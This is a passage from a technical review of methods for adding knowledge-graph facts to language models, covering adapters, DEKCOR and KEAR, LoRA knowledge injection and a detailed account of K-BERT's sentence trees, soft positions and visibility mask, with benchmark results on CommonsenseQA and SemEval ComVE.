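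In their error analysis, adding knowledge corrected 359 of BERT's wrong answers on PhysicalIQA but made 166 right ones wrong. One question asks whether to put salt or sugar on a burnt tongue. The search found a WikiHow article on that problem, but the sentence it returned recommended menthol chewing gum, which doesn't help to choose between salt and sugar. In 33 PhysicalIQA questions, one option contains all the words of the other, so the search returned the same text for both.

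The model sometimes chose the wrong answer even when the system had found a good fact. For a question about what Kendall will want to do after taking the dog to a new dog park, the system found a sentence about someone in the same situation who "wants to socialize with other dog owners". The model chose walking the dog, but the right answer was to meet other dog owners.

### How close the source is to the benchmark

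Mitra and colleagues graded each knowledge source by how closely it was related to the questions. A source is directly derived if the benchmark was built from it, as aNLI was from two collections of short stories. It is partially derived if people substantially reworked it to make the benchmark, as the writers of SocialIQA did with ATOMIC events. It is relevant if it shares no origin with the benchmark but looks useful, as WikiHow does for PhysicalIQA.

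This grading deals with the overlap problem that also affects ConceptNet and CommonsenseQA. On aNLI, RoBERTa reached a validation accuracy of 86.68% with the original stories, 85.84% with only the stories that matched training questions, and 84.97% with a collection of merely relevant text that included ATOMIC. The original stories therefore raised accuracy by less than two points over related text.

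This small advantage is surprising because for 23% of the aNLI items, the retrieved text contained both observations, which means that the system had found the story the question came from. However, crowd workers had written new hypotheses for aNLI, and these shared few words with the original stories, so the model still had to work out which hypothesis fitted the story. Mitra and colleagues also built a test on family relations to check this kind of reasoning separately.

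### Training facts in through adapters

The revision strategy changes all of the encoder's weights, so the encoder can lose some of what it learned from ordinary text. This is known as catastrophic forgetting. Adapters avoid it by leaving the original weights frozen. An adapter is a small trainable module inserted between the existing parts of a network. Lauscher, Majewska and colleagues (2020), in *Common Sense or World Knowledge?*, placed two in each of the 12 layers of the smaller BERT. Each one computes

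Adapter(X) = X + f(X W_d + b_d) W_u + b_u

X holds the token vectors, each with 768 entries. The matrix W_d compresses each vector to 64 entries, f is a nonlinear function, and W_u expands the result back to 768. The offsets b_d and b_u are learned. Because the formula adds this result to X, an adapter with weights close to zero leaves the network's behaviour almost unchanged, and training then introduces helpful corrections. The 24 adapters have about 2.4 million parameters in total, roughly 2% of the model's 110 million.

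Lauscher and colleagues trained one set of adapters on the sentences of Open Mind Common Sense and another on text generated from ConceptNet. A program took random walks of 30 edges each through ConceptNet and turned every edge into a sentence, as in "alcoholism causes stigma. stigma is used in the context of christianity." About 2.3 million walks produced over 34 million sentences. Both sets of adapters learned by predicting hidden words, as in BERT's pretraining.

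On GLUE, a collection of general language tasks, the adapters made no significant difference overall. The average score was 75.1 for plain BERT and between 74.6 and 75.5 for the versions with adapters. Lauscher and colleagues then tested the models on a diagnostic set of inference problems, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Each problem is labelled with the kind of knowledge it needs. The scores below are Matthews correlations multiplied by 100, where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

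| Model | World knowledge | Named entities | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 10.3 | 15.1 | 29.0 |
| Open Mind text, 25,000 training steps | 25.3 | 31.4 | 28.5 |
| Open Mind text, 100,000 steps | 17.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| ConceptNet text, 50,000 steps | 21.1 | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| ConceptNet text, 100,000 steps | 25.6 | 36.5 | 24.4 |

The adapters more than doubled BERT's score on world knowledge in three of the four cases, but lowered its score on common sense in all four. Lauscher and colleagues examined the problems and found that "common sense" meant different things in the labels and in the graph. The world-knowledge problems needed facts that ConceptNet contains, for example that Stockholm is part of Sweden or that a roadster is a car. The problems labelled common sense needed reasoning that no single triple supplies. In one, the statement is "My jokes fully reveal my character",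 and the model has to infer that anyone who believed the jokes would know who the speaker was.

Training on triples can add facts to an encoder, but the benefit appears almost only on questions that need those facts. The effect was also unstable, since four times as much training on Open Mind text removed more than half of the gain on world knowledge. The kind of facts also matters. Bian and colleagues tested ERNIE, a version of BERT also trained on facts about people, places and other named things, and it scored 60.0% on CommonsenseQA, below plain BERT's 63.6%.

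Training on generated sentences might also damage a model's grasp of ordinary language. Colon-Hernandez, Havasi and colleagues (2021), in *Combining pre-trained language models and structured knowledge*, raised this concern about systems that learn from phrases such as "cat located at housing". Lauscher and colleagues' results offer some support for it. On the GLUE task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, plain BERT scored 52.1 and the two ConceptNet versions scored 49.8 and 48.8. But the version with less training on Open Mind text, which people wrote, also scored only 49.5, so clumsy wording can't fully explain the drop.

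### Adding definitions, and a score above the human one

A triple relates two concepts but doesn't define them, so Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Fusing Context Into Knowledge Graph for Commonsense Question Answering*, added dictionary definitions to the input. Their system, DEKCOR, gives ALBERT the question and one option, the Wiktionary definition of the main concept in each, and a single ConceptNet triple. If an edge connects the two concepts, DEKCOR uses that triple. Otherwise, it multiplies the ConceptNet weight of each triple about the option by N/Nᵣ, where N is the number of triples about the option and Nᵣ is the number of those with the same relation, and picks the triple with the highest result. For example, if an option has 20 triples, of which ten are RelatedTo and one is CapableOf, DEKCOR multiplies the weight of the CapableOf triple by 20 and the weight of each RelatedTo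 triple by 2.

On the CommonsenseQA development set, ALBERT scored 78.9% with neither definitions nor the triple, 80.3% with definitions, 82.0% with the triple and 84.7% with both. The triple helped more than the definitions, and each helped more when the other was present. On one question, about which quirk bats do not have, the model chose eating bugs when it had no definitions. Given the definition of "bat", which mentions that bats eat insects, it correctly chose laying eggs. On the test set, DEKCOR scored 80.7% as a single model and 83.3% as an ensemble of seven.

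Later that year, the same team followed with KEAR, described in *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). KEAR's plain-text input contains the triples and definitions, plus ten similar questions with their correct answers, taken from the training data of CommonsenseQA and up to 16 other datasets. KEAR scored 89.4% on the CommonsenseQA test set, against 88.9% for humans.

The claim of human parity needs some qualification, because KEAR's 89.4% came from a vote among 39 models, chosen from 48 by their results on the development set. The best single model scored 86.1%. The human score also combines the answers of five workers, so both sides benefited from voting. But the human score covers only 100 questions, which makes it uncertain by about three points in either direction. KEAR's lead amounts to about six of the 1,140 test questions, so the scores support a tie but not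 a win for KEAR.

The breakdown by source is more informative. These are development-set accuracies for KEAR's strongest single encoder, DeBERTaV3-large, which has 418 million parameters.

| Addition to the input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84.6 |
| Dictionary definitions | 85.1 |
| ConceptNet triple | 86.7 |
| Similar training questions | 87.1 |
| All three | 91.2 |

The knowledge graph added 2.1 points, less than the solved training questions did. In one of the team's examples, the model has to name something that has a surface with many sides, and the retrieved training question has the same answer, a tetrahedron. The retrieved question helps, but it isn't commonsense knowledge in the sense of a stored general fact.

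Xu and colleagues also argued that outside knowledge reduces the need for ever larger models. A fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 73.0% on the same questions, 18 points behind KEAR's best single model. However, DeBERTaV3-large already led GPT-3 by 11.6 points before it received any facts, so most of the difference came from the choice of encoder and its pretraining.

### What has replaced these methods

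Large language models have since replaced BERT-style models for this kind of work. People usually give large models facts by writing them in the prompt, which is the open-book strategy without the fine-tuning. They still choose the order of facts and question by trial and error. Mitra and colleagues put the facts first, while *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) reports that large models did better in early experiments when the facts came after the question, possibly because the question then shows which facts matter.

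LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common successor to Lauscher and colleagues' adapters for training facts into the weights. It also freezes the model, but it adds a correction to existing weight matrices instead of inserting new modules. A matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are small matrices whose product is the same size as W. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row.

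*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) used rank-1 LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B facts it had got wrong. The facts were triples from DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, turned into questions and answers with templates. The model learned up to 500 new facts almost perfectly, but it also almost stopped declining to answer. Before training it declined about 15% of the questions, and afterwards it almost never did, whether or not it had the answer. After learning only ten facts, one version answered "Alençon" 9,393 times, while the original model's most frequent answer came up 661 times. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, also fell as the number of new facts grew. Mixing in facts the model already had reduced some of the damage.

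Such modules can also hold only a limited amount. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained LoRA modules to memorise random sequences and measured a capacity of 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. In ConceptNet, identifying one of 1.08 million English nodes takes about 20 bits, so a triple with two nodes and one of 36 relations takes about 45 bits, and 3 million triples take roughly 135 million. If Lauscher and colleagues' 2.4 million adapter parameters had a similar capacity, they could hold at most about 8 million bits, or 6% of the graph. A more efficient encoding would need fewer bits per triple, and BERT had already learned some of the facts, but adapters of that size could not have stored all of ConceptNet.

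Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, compared putting text in the prompt with training it into the weights, using documents instead of triples. They asked Qwen3-8B questions about documents that were mostly new to it. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model scored 24.9 with no document and 73.6 with the document in the prompt. When the document was trained into the weights, it scored 64.5 with LoRA, 62.2 with inserted adapters and 59.8 with full fine-tuning.

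Weights did much worse when the system had to find the right document itself. Rakotonirina and colleagues gave each document its own LoRA module and averaged the modules of the documents a search returned. On questions about technical support, accuracy fell from 57.4% with one retrieved document to 23.5% with three. A prompt avoids this problem because a system can place several texts one after another. The best alternative to the prompt was to replace the document's text with a trained set of keys and values, the vectors that attention uses. These sets also work when placed one after another. They matched the prompt in this setting but reduced the model's scores on unrelated tasks by 6%.

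Facts trained into the weights are also harder to retrieve. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on a fact can retrieve it only through the form of request used in training, unless earlier training has taught the model to retrieve facts through other forms. This may partly explain why Lauscher and colleagues' gains were so narrow, although nobody has tested it on their adapters.

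Some newer work tries to combine the two routes. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a separate network, called a hypernetwork, that reads triples written as sentences and computes weight changes for a frozen language model. Each training example gives the hypernetwork four facts, only one of them relevant to the question, so it has to learn to keep the others from affecting the model's weights.

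## K-BERT: facts attached to words inside the sentence

K-BERT puts each triple directly after the word it describes and restricts which other words can attend to it. When a system instead writes facts next to the question, the input doesn't mark which word each fact is about. Researchers at Peking University, Tencent and Beijing Normal University designed K-BERT for specialist Chinese texts such as medical records, which an encoder pretrained on Wikipedia handles poorly. Although they didn't design it for commonsense tasks, a modified version later came first in Subtask A of ComVE.

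### The two problems

*K-BERT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) starts from the problem that teaching an encoder facts through text is expensive. To learn that paracetamol can treat a cold, BERT would need a pretraining corpus in which the two words often occur together, and most users can't afford to pretrain a model. A knowledge graph holds the same fact in one triple. However, the graph's entity vectors don't match the encoder's word vectors, and adding words from the triple to a sentence can distort its meaning.

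The mismatch arises because BERT learns its word vectors from running text, while the usual graph methods learn a vector for each node from the edges around it. The two are trained separately, so the tenth entry of BERT's vector for "Beijing" is unrelated to the tenth entry of a graph method's vector for Beijing, and an encoder can't simply mix the two vectors. Liu and colleagues call this the heterogeneous embedding space problem. Earlier researchers had trained both kinds of vector together, but that still requires storing a vector for every node. With vectors as long as BERT's, five million nodes would take about 15 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

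K-BERT solves this by having no node vectors. It writes each triple in tokens from BERT's vocabulary, so "Apple" in a triple starts with the same vector as "Apple" in a sentence. The disadvantage is that different nodes can become the same token. A graph may have separate nodes for Apple the company and apple the fruit, but if both become the same token, the encoder has to tell them apart from the surrounding words.

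Writing the triples out as text worsens the other problem, knowledge noise, because the encoder now processes extra words in the middle of the sentence. The rest of K-BERT's design is meant to limit this noise.

### From a sentence to a sentence tree

K-BERT prepares its input in two steps. K-Query picks out the entity names in the sentence and retrieves their triples from the graph. K-Inject then attaches each triple to the name it belongs to. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about Tim Cook visiting Beijing, for which K-Query returns three triples: (Tim Cook, CEO, Apple), (Beijing, capital, China) and (Beijing, is-a, City). K-Inject drops the heads, which are already in the sentence, and attaches the rest as side branches. The result is a sentence tree, which they write as

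t = { w₀, w₁, …, wᵢ{(rᵢ₀, wᵢ₀), …, (rᵢₖ, wᵢₖ)}, …, wₙ }

The w's outside the inner braces are the original words. The inner braces after wᵢ hold its branches, each a relation r and a tail w.

The tree has a fixed depth of one, so inserted words get no branches of their own. K-BERT can add that Tim Cook is CEO of Apple, but it can't then add that Apple is a company. If an answer depends on two linked facts, the second enters the input only if its head is also in the sentence.

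K-Query also doesn't check whether the facts it retrieves are relevant. Bhana and van Zyl (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning*, point out that the original K-BERT takes the first few results without considering the sentence they will be added to. Liu and colleagues named filtering by context as future work. The design therefore does little to keep irrelevant facts out and relies on limiting their effect once they are added.

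### Flattening and soft positions

BERT takes a sequence as input, so K-BERT flattens the tree by placing each branch directly after its word. This turns the example into "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China is-a City now". If an encoder processed this as ordinary text, it would treat Apple, not Tim Cook, as the visitor to Beijing.

The position embeddings correct part of the disruption caused by the inserted facts. BERT normally numbers tokens by their place in the sequence, which Liu and colleagues call the hard position. K-BERT instead uses the soft position, where the original words keep the numbers they would have without any insertions, and each branch continues counting from the word it is attached to.

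| Token | CLS | Tim | Cook | CEO | Apple | is | visiting | Beijing | capital | China | is-a | City | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Soft position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Soft positions place "is" at position 3, directly after "Cook" at 2, as in the original sentence. With hard positions it would be at 5, and two words would separate the verb from its subject.

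But several tokens now share a position number. "CEO" and "is" are both at 3, and "capital", "is-a" and "now" are all at 6. If every token could attend to every other, the encoder would treat "CEO" and "is" as occupying the same place, although they are unrelated. K-BERT prevents this with a mask.

### The visible matrix

The visible matrix M has one row and one column for every token in the flattened sequence. The entry Mᵢⱼ is 0 if tokens i and j are in the same branch, and minus infinity otherwise. The original sentence counts as a branch, and a word with attached facts belongs both to the sentence and to each of its own branches. Each row of the partial matrix below, taken from the example, shows which tokens one token may attend to.

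| | CLS | Cook | Apple | Beijing | China | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0 | 0 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Cook | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Apple | −∞ | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Beijing | 0 | 0 | −∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| China | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| City | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | −∞ | 0 |

"China" and "City" both describe Beijing, but they can't attend to each other because they come from different triples. Position numbers alone don't show which relation goes with which tail, since "capital" and "is-a" are both at 6, and "China" and "City" are both at 7. The mask resolves this by letting "China" attend to "capital" but not to "is-a", so its vector incorporates the right relation in the first layer.

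K-BERT adds M to the attention scores before the softmax:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax((QKᵀ + M) / √dₖ) V

Where M is 0, the score doesn't change, and where M is minus infinity, the weight becomes zero. Suppose the CLS token has the following scores for five of the other tokens, already divided by √dₖ.

| Token | Score | Weight without mask | Weight with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 2 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
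| Beijing | 1 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| visiting | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Apple (inserted) | 2 | 0.35 | 0 |
| China (inserted) | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |

Without the mask, the two inserted words take nearly half of the attention. The mask gives the three original words the same weights they would have if K-BERT had inserted nothing.

### How an inserted fact reaches the answer

CLS receives information about Apple indirectly, through "Cook". In one layer, "Cook" attends to "Apple" and takes up some of its information. In the next layer, CLS attends to "Cook", whose vector now contains that information. Liu and colleagues see this indirect path as the strength of the method, because "Apple" enriches the meaning of "Cook" without directly affecting the sentence.

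With soft positions and the mask, K-BERT's first layer gives every original word that has no facts attached the same vector as plain BERT with the same weights, because the word has the same starting vector and position and attends to the same words. Among the original words, only the names with facts attached get different vectors. From the second layer on, the other words' vectors begin to change too, as they attend to those names.

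The mask keeps facts attached to different words apart only in the first two layers. Liu and colleagues want the representation of "Apple" to be unaffected by "China", and the mask does block any direct effect. But "Beijing" takes in information from "China" in the first layer, "Cook" from "Beijing" in the second, and "Apple" from "Cook" in the third. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, so any token can influence any other for most of the network. The mask delays the influence of inserted facts and routes it through the words they describe.

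The detour could also make a commonsense task harder. In "all whales are small", the branch from (whale, HasProperty, big) puts "big" at soft position 4, the same position as "small". Detecting the contradiction requires comparing these two words, but the mask stops them from attending to each other. "Whales" has to attend to "big" first, and "small" can then get that information from "whales" a layer later. If the fact is written next to the sentence as plain text, "small" can attend to "big" from the first layer. Twelve layers are more than enough for the longer route, but the mask is meant to protect the original sentence's meaning, which may not help when the task is to recognize that the sentence is false.

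### What the method costs

K-BERT adds no parameters to the smaller BERT. Its weights have the same shapes and roles, so a user can load a published BERT into it and start fine-tuning. The graph is a separate file, so a user can correct or replace a triple by editing that file.

Liu and colleagues also left the graph out of pretraining, so K-BERT uses it only in fine-tuning and when it answers. They reasoned that repeated insertion would make the vectors for the two names in a triple almost the same, and the model would lose the difference in meaning. Because the encoder first sees a branch during fine-tuning, it has to learn what a branch is, and when to use one, from the labelled examples of a single task.

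The extra computation comes from attention, which computes a score for every pair of tokens. A sentence of 12 tokens needs 144 scores in each attention head. Adding six branches of three tokens each brings the sequence to 30 tokens and the number of scores to 900, or 6.25 times as many. If each branch is attached to a single token, the mask allows only 234 of these pairs: 144 within the sentence and 15 for each branch. But an ordinary implementation computes all 900 scores and then discards the ones the mask excludes.

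Memory can also be a problem, because each example needs its own matrix. Bhana and van Zyl trained on 110,400 news articles cut to 128 tokens, for which the matrices would take about 1.8 gigabytes even at one byte per entry. Because the matrices are symmetric, they stored only half of each one and rebuilt the full matrices for each batch. They also found a flaw in how the original shortens long sentence pairs, which could cut far more from one sentence than the other. They gave each sentence half of the space and let either one use what the other left over.

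### Twelve Chinese tasks

Liu and colleagues tested K-BERT on twelve Chinese tasks, none of them a commonsense benchmark. They used three graphs. They kept 5.17 million triples from CN-DBpedia, an encyclopedic graph. HowNet, with 52,576 triples, breaks Chinese words into basic units of meaning. They built the third graph, MedicalKG. Its 13,864 triples assign medical terms to types such as symptoms, diseases and treatments.

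They also used two versions of the plain encoder. Google's Chinese BERT was pretrained on the Chinese Wikipedia (1.2 gigabytes), and their own BERT was pretrained on the same text plus 3.7 gigabytes of questions and answers from the web. The two versions make it possible to compare adding a graph with pretraining on more text. The table gives test scores in percent, with CN-DBpedia as the graph. The scores are accuracy for the first six tasks, F1 for the last five, and mean reciprocal rank for open-domain answer matching. Mean reciprocal rank is 100 if the right answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

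| Task | Google BERT | With graph | BERT with extra text | With extra text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, book reviews | 87.5 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Sentiment, hotel reviews | 94.3 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Sentiment, shopping reviews | 96.3 | 96.5 | 97.1 | 97.0 |
| Sentiment, Weibo posts | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Inference between sentences (XNLI) | 75.4 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
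| Question similarity (LCQMC) | 86.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 86.9 |
| Answer matching, open domain | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| Entity recognition, general (MSRA) | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.6 | 95.6 |
| Answer selection, finance | 83.9 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| Answer selection, law | 86.4 | 87.5 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| Entity recognition, finance | 86.1 | 87.4 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| Entity recognition, medicine | 92.5 | 93.8 | 92.7 | 94.1 |

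The largest gains are in entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and labelling their type. On the MSRA news data, CN-DBpedia raised F1 from 93.6% to 95.7%. On medical records, MedicalKG raised F1 from 92.5% to 94.2%, more than CN-DBpedia did. These gains are the most convincing in the table because they remained when Liu and colleagues used the BERT trained on extra text.

Entity recognition is also an unusually easy task for a graph to help with. Encyclopedia entries are largely for names, so a string that matches one is probably a name, whatever fact the triple contains. MedicalKG helps more directly, since a triple that classes a term as a disease nearly gives the label the model has to predict. Liu and colleagues did not try inserting random triples after the matched words, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the gain came from the content of the facts. ConceptNet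 and CommonsenseQA are a similar case, because the graph is close to the source of the answers.

The K-BERT paper concludes that the graph had no significant effect on sentiment tasks, because words such as "terrible" are enough to judge a review. On hotel reviews, the graph added 1.0 point to Google's BERT. Extra pretraining text alone added 1.4 points, and the graph then added only 0.1 more. The graph also helped less after extra pretraining when averaged over all twelve tasks, adding 0.85 points to Google's BERT and 0.4 to the BERT with extra text.

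Liu and colleagues argue that the graph helped more than the additional text. It did on eight of the twelve tasks, including every one that involves entities or selecting answers, but the text helped more on three of the four sentiment tasks and on XNLI. XNLI is the task closest to common sense, since it requires deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the better-pretrained encoder, adding CN-DBpedia lowered XNLI accuracy from 76.3% to 75.9%.

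For answer selection in law and finance, adding the graph led Google's BERT to accept more answers. On the legal questions, recall (the share of right answers that the model found) rose from 90.1% to 93.8%, while precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) fell from 83.1% to 82.1%. On the financial questions, recall also rose and precision fell slightly. F1 rose by about a point on both, but the graph would not have helped a user who mainly wanted to avoid wrong answers.

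The K-BERT paper also concludes that the graph should suit the task, with HowNet better for comparing the meaning of sentences and CN-DBpedia better for questions and entities. The evidence for HowNet is thin. With Google's BERT, the two graphs were within 0.1 points of each other on both sentence-pair tasks, and HowNet led clearly only on XNLI with the other encoder. In the results listed in Novaal's archived copy of *K-BERT*, the project's released code, CN-DBpedia leads on XNLI instead, with 77.4% to HowNet's 77.1%. That CN-DBpedia score is 1.4 points above the published one, a bigger difference than most of the gains in the table. The code does reproduce the entity results, with an F1 of 95.6% on MSRA and 94.4% on the medical records.

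### Removing the parts one at a time

Liu and colleagues tested soft positions and the visible matrix by removing each in turn on two tasks, the legal questions with CN-DBpedia and the medical records with MedicalKG. Removing either one lowered the score on both tasks. On the legal questions, K-BERT without the visible matrix did worse than plain BERT, so the inserted facts hurt performance when the matrix did not limit which tokens could attend to them.

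This is good evidence that knowledge noise exists and that the mask reduces it, but it is less clear how far the result extends. Legal questions are much longer than "all whales are small", and they contain many names, each of which brings in its own triples. The experiment also tests only one way of choosing triples. A system that inserted one well-chosen fact would have less noise to suppress and might gain little from the mask.

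K-BERT also reached its best score on the legal questions after two passes through the training data, while BERT needed four. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that K-BERT learns faster. That would help when training takes a lot of compute, although the comparison comes from a single dataset.

### K-BERT in English

The original K-BERT follows Chinese BERT in treating each character as a token. In English, a name often spans several words, and BERT may split a single word into several tokens. Bhana and van Zyl therefore attached facts to groups of tokens. All tokens of a name such as "Manchester United" share one set of branches, and the visible matrix lets each token attend to them. Otherwise, K-BERT would have to repeat the same facts for each token.

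They took their facts from Wikidata, a public graph with nearly 100 million items, but kept only English items about business, sports, people, cities and countries. For each item they used its label, aliases, description and the classes it belongs to. They also gave K-Query the relevance test it lacked:

1. A small pretrained model finds the names in the sentence, and the program looks them up in Wikidata.
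2. A pretrained Transformer turns each candidate's facts into a vector, and does the same for the sentence.
3. The program compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.
4. It inserts the most similar candidate, but only if the similarity is above a threshold. The best thresholds were 0.5 on one dataset and 0.6 on the other.

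Bhana and van Zyl ran every experiment ten times with different random seeds and tested the differences for statistical significance, which Liu and colleagues had not done. The first dataset, STS-B, contains sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The score is the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ones, multiplied by 100. Plain BERT scored 85.73 and K-BERT 85.66. Leaving out aliases, classes or descriptions made no significant difference. When they chose the facts by hand, K-BERT scored 85.65. They concluded that this task depends more on understanding language than on having facts.

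In tasks with two sentences, similar sentences share words, so K-BERT inserts the same facts into both, which might make them look more alike than they are. Bhana and van Zyl tested this on STS-B. They compared inserting facts into both sentences with inserting them into only one, and found no significant bias.

The other dataset was AG News, in which a model sorts articles into world news, business, sports, and science and technology.

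| Model | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT | 94.60 |
| K-BERT, automatic selection | 94.65 |
| K-BERT, automatic selection, facts only where there is room | 94.69 |
| K-BERT, facts chosen by hand | 95.24 |

The 0.05-point gain from automatic selection amounts to about four of the 7,600 test articles, and chance could easily explain it. In the third row, the program inserted facts only if they didn't push any of the article past the 128-token limit. That helped a little, but the gain over BERT was still not significant. Choosing facts by hand gave a significant gain of about 0.6 points.

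Bhana and van Zyl take this to show that the method works once the noise is gone. The gain is real, but the test is generous. In their example of a hand-picked fact, they add "football club" to an article that mentions Manchester United, unless the article already contains those words. A person who adds that phrase has almost classified the article as sports. The experiment puts an upper limit on the possible gain from better fact selection on this task, and the limit is low because BERT was already right about 95% of the time.

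*Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026) reports the same result from a similar test with plain insertion. It compares classifiers that read a paper's abstract, triples extracted from it, or both. The abstract alone gave the best results over five random seeds. These triples came from the text itself, so they could add less information than facts from an outside graph.

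### Uses since 2025

Developers still use K-BERT in specialist fields, as Liu and colleagues intended. *MSA K-BERT* (2025) applies it to classifying the intent of medical texts. *Behavior-Rule Inference Based on Hyponymy–Hypernymy Knowledge Tree* (2025) adapts it to predict which legal rules apply to a description of what someone did. The facts come from trees of broader and narrower terms, in which, for example, "beagle" would sit under "canine" and "canine" under "mammal".

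To build such a tree from n terms, a BERT-style model first scores all n(n − 1) ordered pairs for whether one term is a broader version of the other. An algorithm then picks the n − 1 links that form the tree with the highest total score. The legal-text system also replaces BERT with RoBERTa and doubles the maximum input from 256 to 512 tokens, because the shorter limit cut off information. Long legal documents leave less room for K-BERT's branches than short sentences do.

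The choice of triples remains the weak point, even with a relevance test. *GraphMERT* (2025), a related design that also attaches triples to tokens as leaves, selects them by their similarity to the text. With similarity alone, a small set of triples whose tails contained common keywords of the field scored highly for many texts, and relations such as "isa" took most of the available places. The selection procedure therefore alternates between keeping the highest-scoring triples and balancing the relations.

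*BEACON* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence tree and the mask with GPT-2, a text-generating model rather than an encoder, to predict whether two drugs interact. The tree for each drug holds its targets, the enzymes that break it down and the biological pathways it affects. The mask keeps the facts about one drug separate from those about the other. On a standard benchmark, BEACON scored 0.964, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.920 for the best of five earlier methods. Those methods differ from BEACON in much more than the mask, so the higher score can't be attributed to the mask. The input is also almost entirely facts from the graph, with no ordinary sentence for them to distort.

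## How much insertion gained in the SemEval-2020 commonsense contest

The K-BERT paper includes no commonsense benchmark, so the ComVE contest is the closest thing to a direct test. Two teams attached ConceptNet triples to words in the contest's sentences, and each came first in one subtask. Both teams reported their encoder's score without the added facts, and several rivals used the same encoders with no knowledge graph.

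### What the items give away

For each item, one crowd worker wrote the sensible statement, the nonsensical one, the correct reason and two wrong reasons. Wang and colleagues told the workers to make the two statements about equally long, to reuse words from the nonsensical statement in the wrong reasons, and to make the wrong reasons true in themselves. Otherwise, a model could reject a wrong reason without reading the statement it was supposed to explain.

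These rules worked well for Subtask A. In the test set, the sensible statements average 7.25 words and the nonsensical ones 7.36, and the most common words are about equally frequent in both. The rules worked less well for Subtask B, where the correct reasons contain more negations than the wrong ones and are longer, by about 4% in the training data and 11% in the test data (8.09 words against 7.29). A model can therefore do better than chance by preferring longer reasons that contain negations.

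Of the 1,997 development and test items, 12 share a nonsensical statement with a training item, and 36 share a correct reason with one. Tens of items follow obvious patterns such as "put X into Y". Because the item writers took prompts from Open Mind Common Sense, Wang and colleagues warned that the high scores "may also indicate data leaking to some extent".

That overlap with ConceptNet's own source should help insertion, so a small gain on Subtask A, which also has few known cues, is more discouraging than a small gain on an unrelated benchmark.

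### The winning entry in Subtask A

Zhang and colleagues built their system on the largest ALBERT model. They looked up only rare words and took triples from one ConceptNet relation at a time. They also changed K-BERT's sentence tree so that each branch starts with a copy of the triple's head, which K-BERT drops, and changed the visible matrix so that this copy stands between the fact and the original word.

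For "all whales are small" with two triples, the flattened input has 12 tokens:

| Token | CLS | all | whales | whale | HasProperty | big | whale | IsA | mammal | are | small | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Soft position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Counting the tokens gives HasProperty hard position 4 and soft position 3, which agrees with the paper's diagram. The paper's prose gives 3 and 2, but those are the positions of the copied "whale" in front of it. Each copy has the same soft position as the word it copies, and the relation and tail keep the soft positions they would have in the original K-BERT.

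In the original K-BERT, "whales" attends directly to "HasProperty" and "big". In the modified version, "whales" attends only to a copied "whale", which attends to the relation and the tail. Zhang and colleagues describe the copy as a version of the word enriched by the fact.

The change reduces the number of inserted tokens that the original word attends to. With the original mask, "whales" would attend to the six tokens of the sentence and four inserted ones, so if all scores were equal, 40% of its attention would go to inserted tokens. With the modified mask, it attends to only two inserted copies, and the share falls to 25%. However, information from "big" takes longer to reach "small". It reaches the copy in the first layer, "whales" in the second and "small" in the third, one layer later than with the original mask.

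They tested ten relations separately, with both the original K-BERT design and their own. The table gives accuracy on Subtask A in percent.

| System | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT without facts | 96.49 | 96.00 |
| Original K-BERT design, average of ten relations | 96.56 | 96.39 |
| Modified design, average of ten relations | 96.73 | 96.48 |
| Modified design, HasContext only | 97.09 | 96.50 |
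| Modified design, Synonym only | 96.79 | 96.70 |

On the 1,000-item test set, the modified design gained about half a point on average, or five items, and the original design gained four. The two differ by only about one item, so the new mask had no measurable effect. On the development set, the original design's average lead over plain ALBERT was less than one item, and it did worse than plain ALBERT with three of the ten relations.

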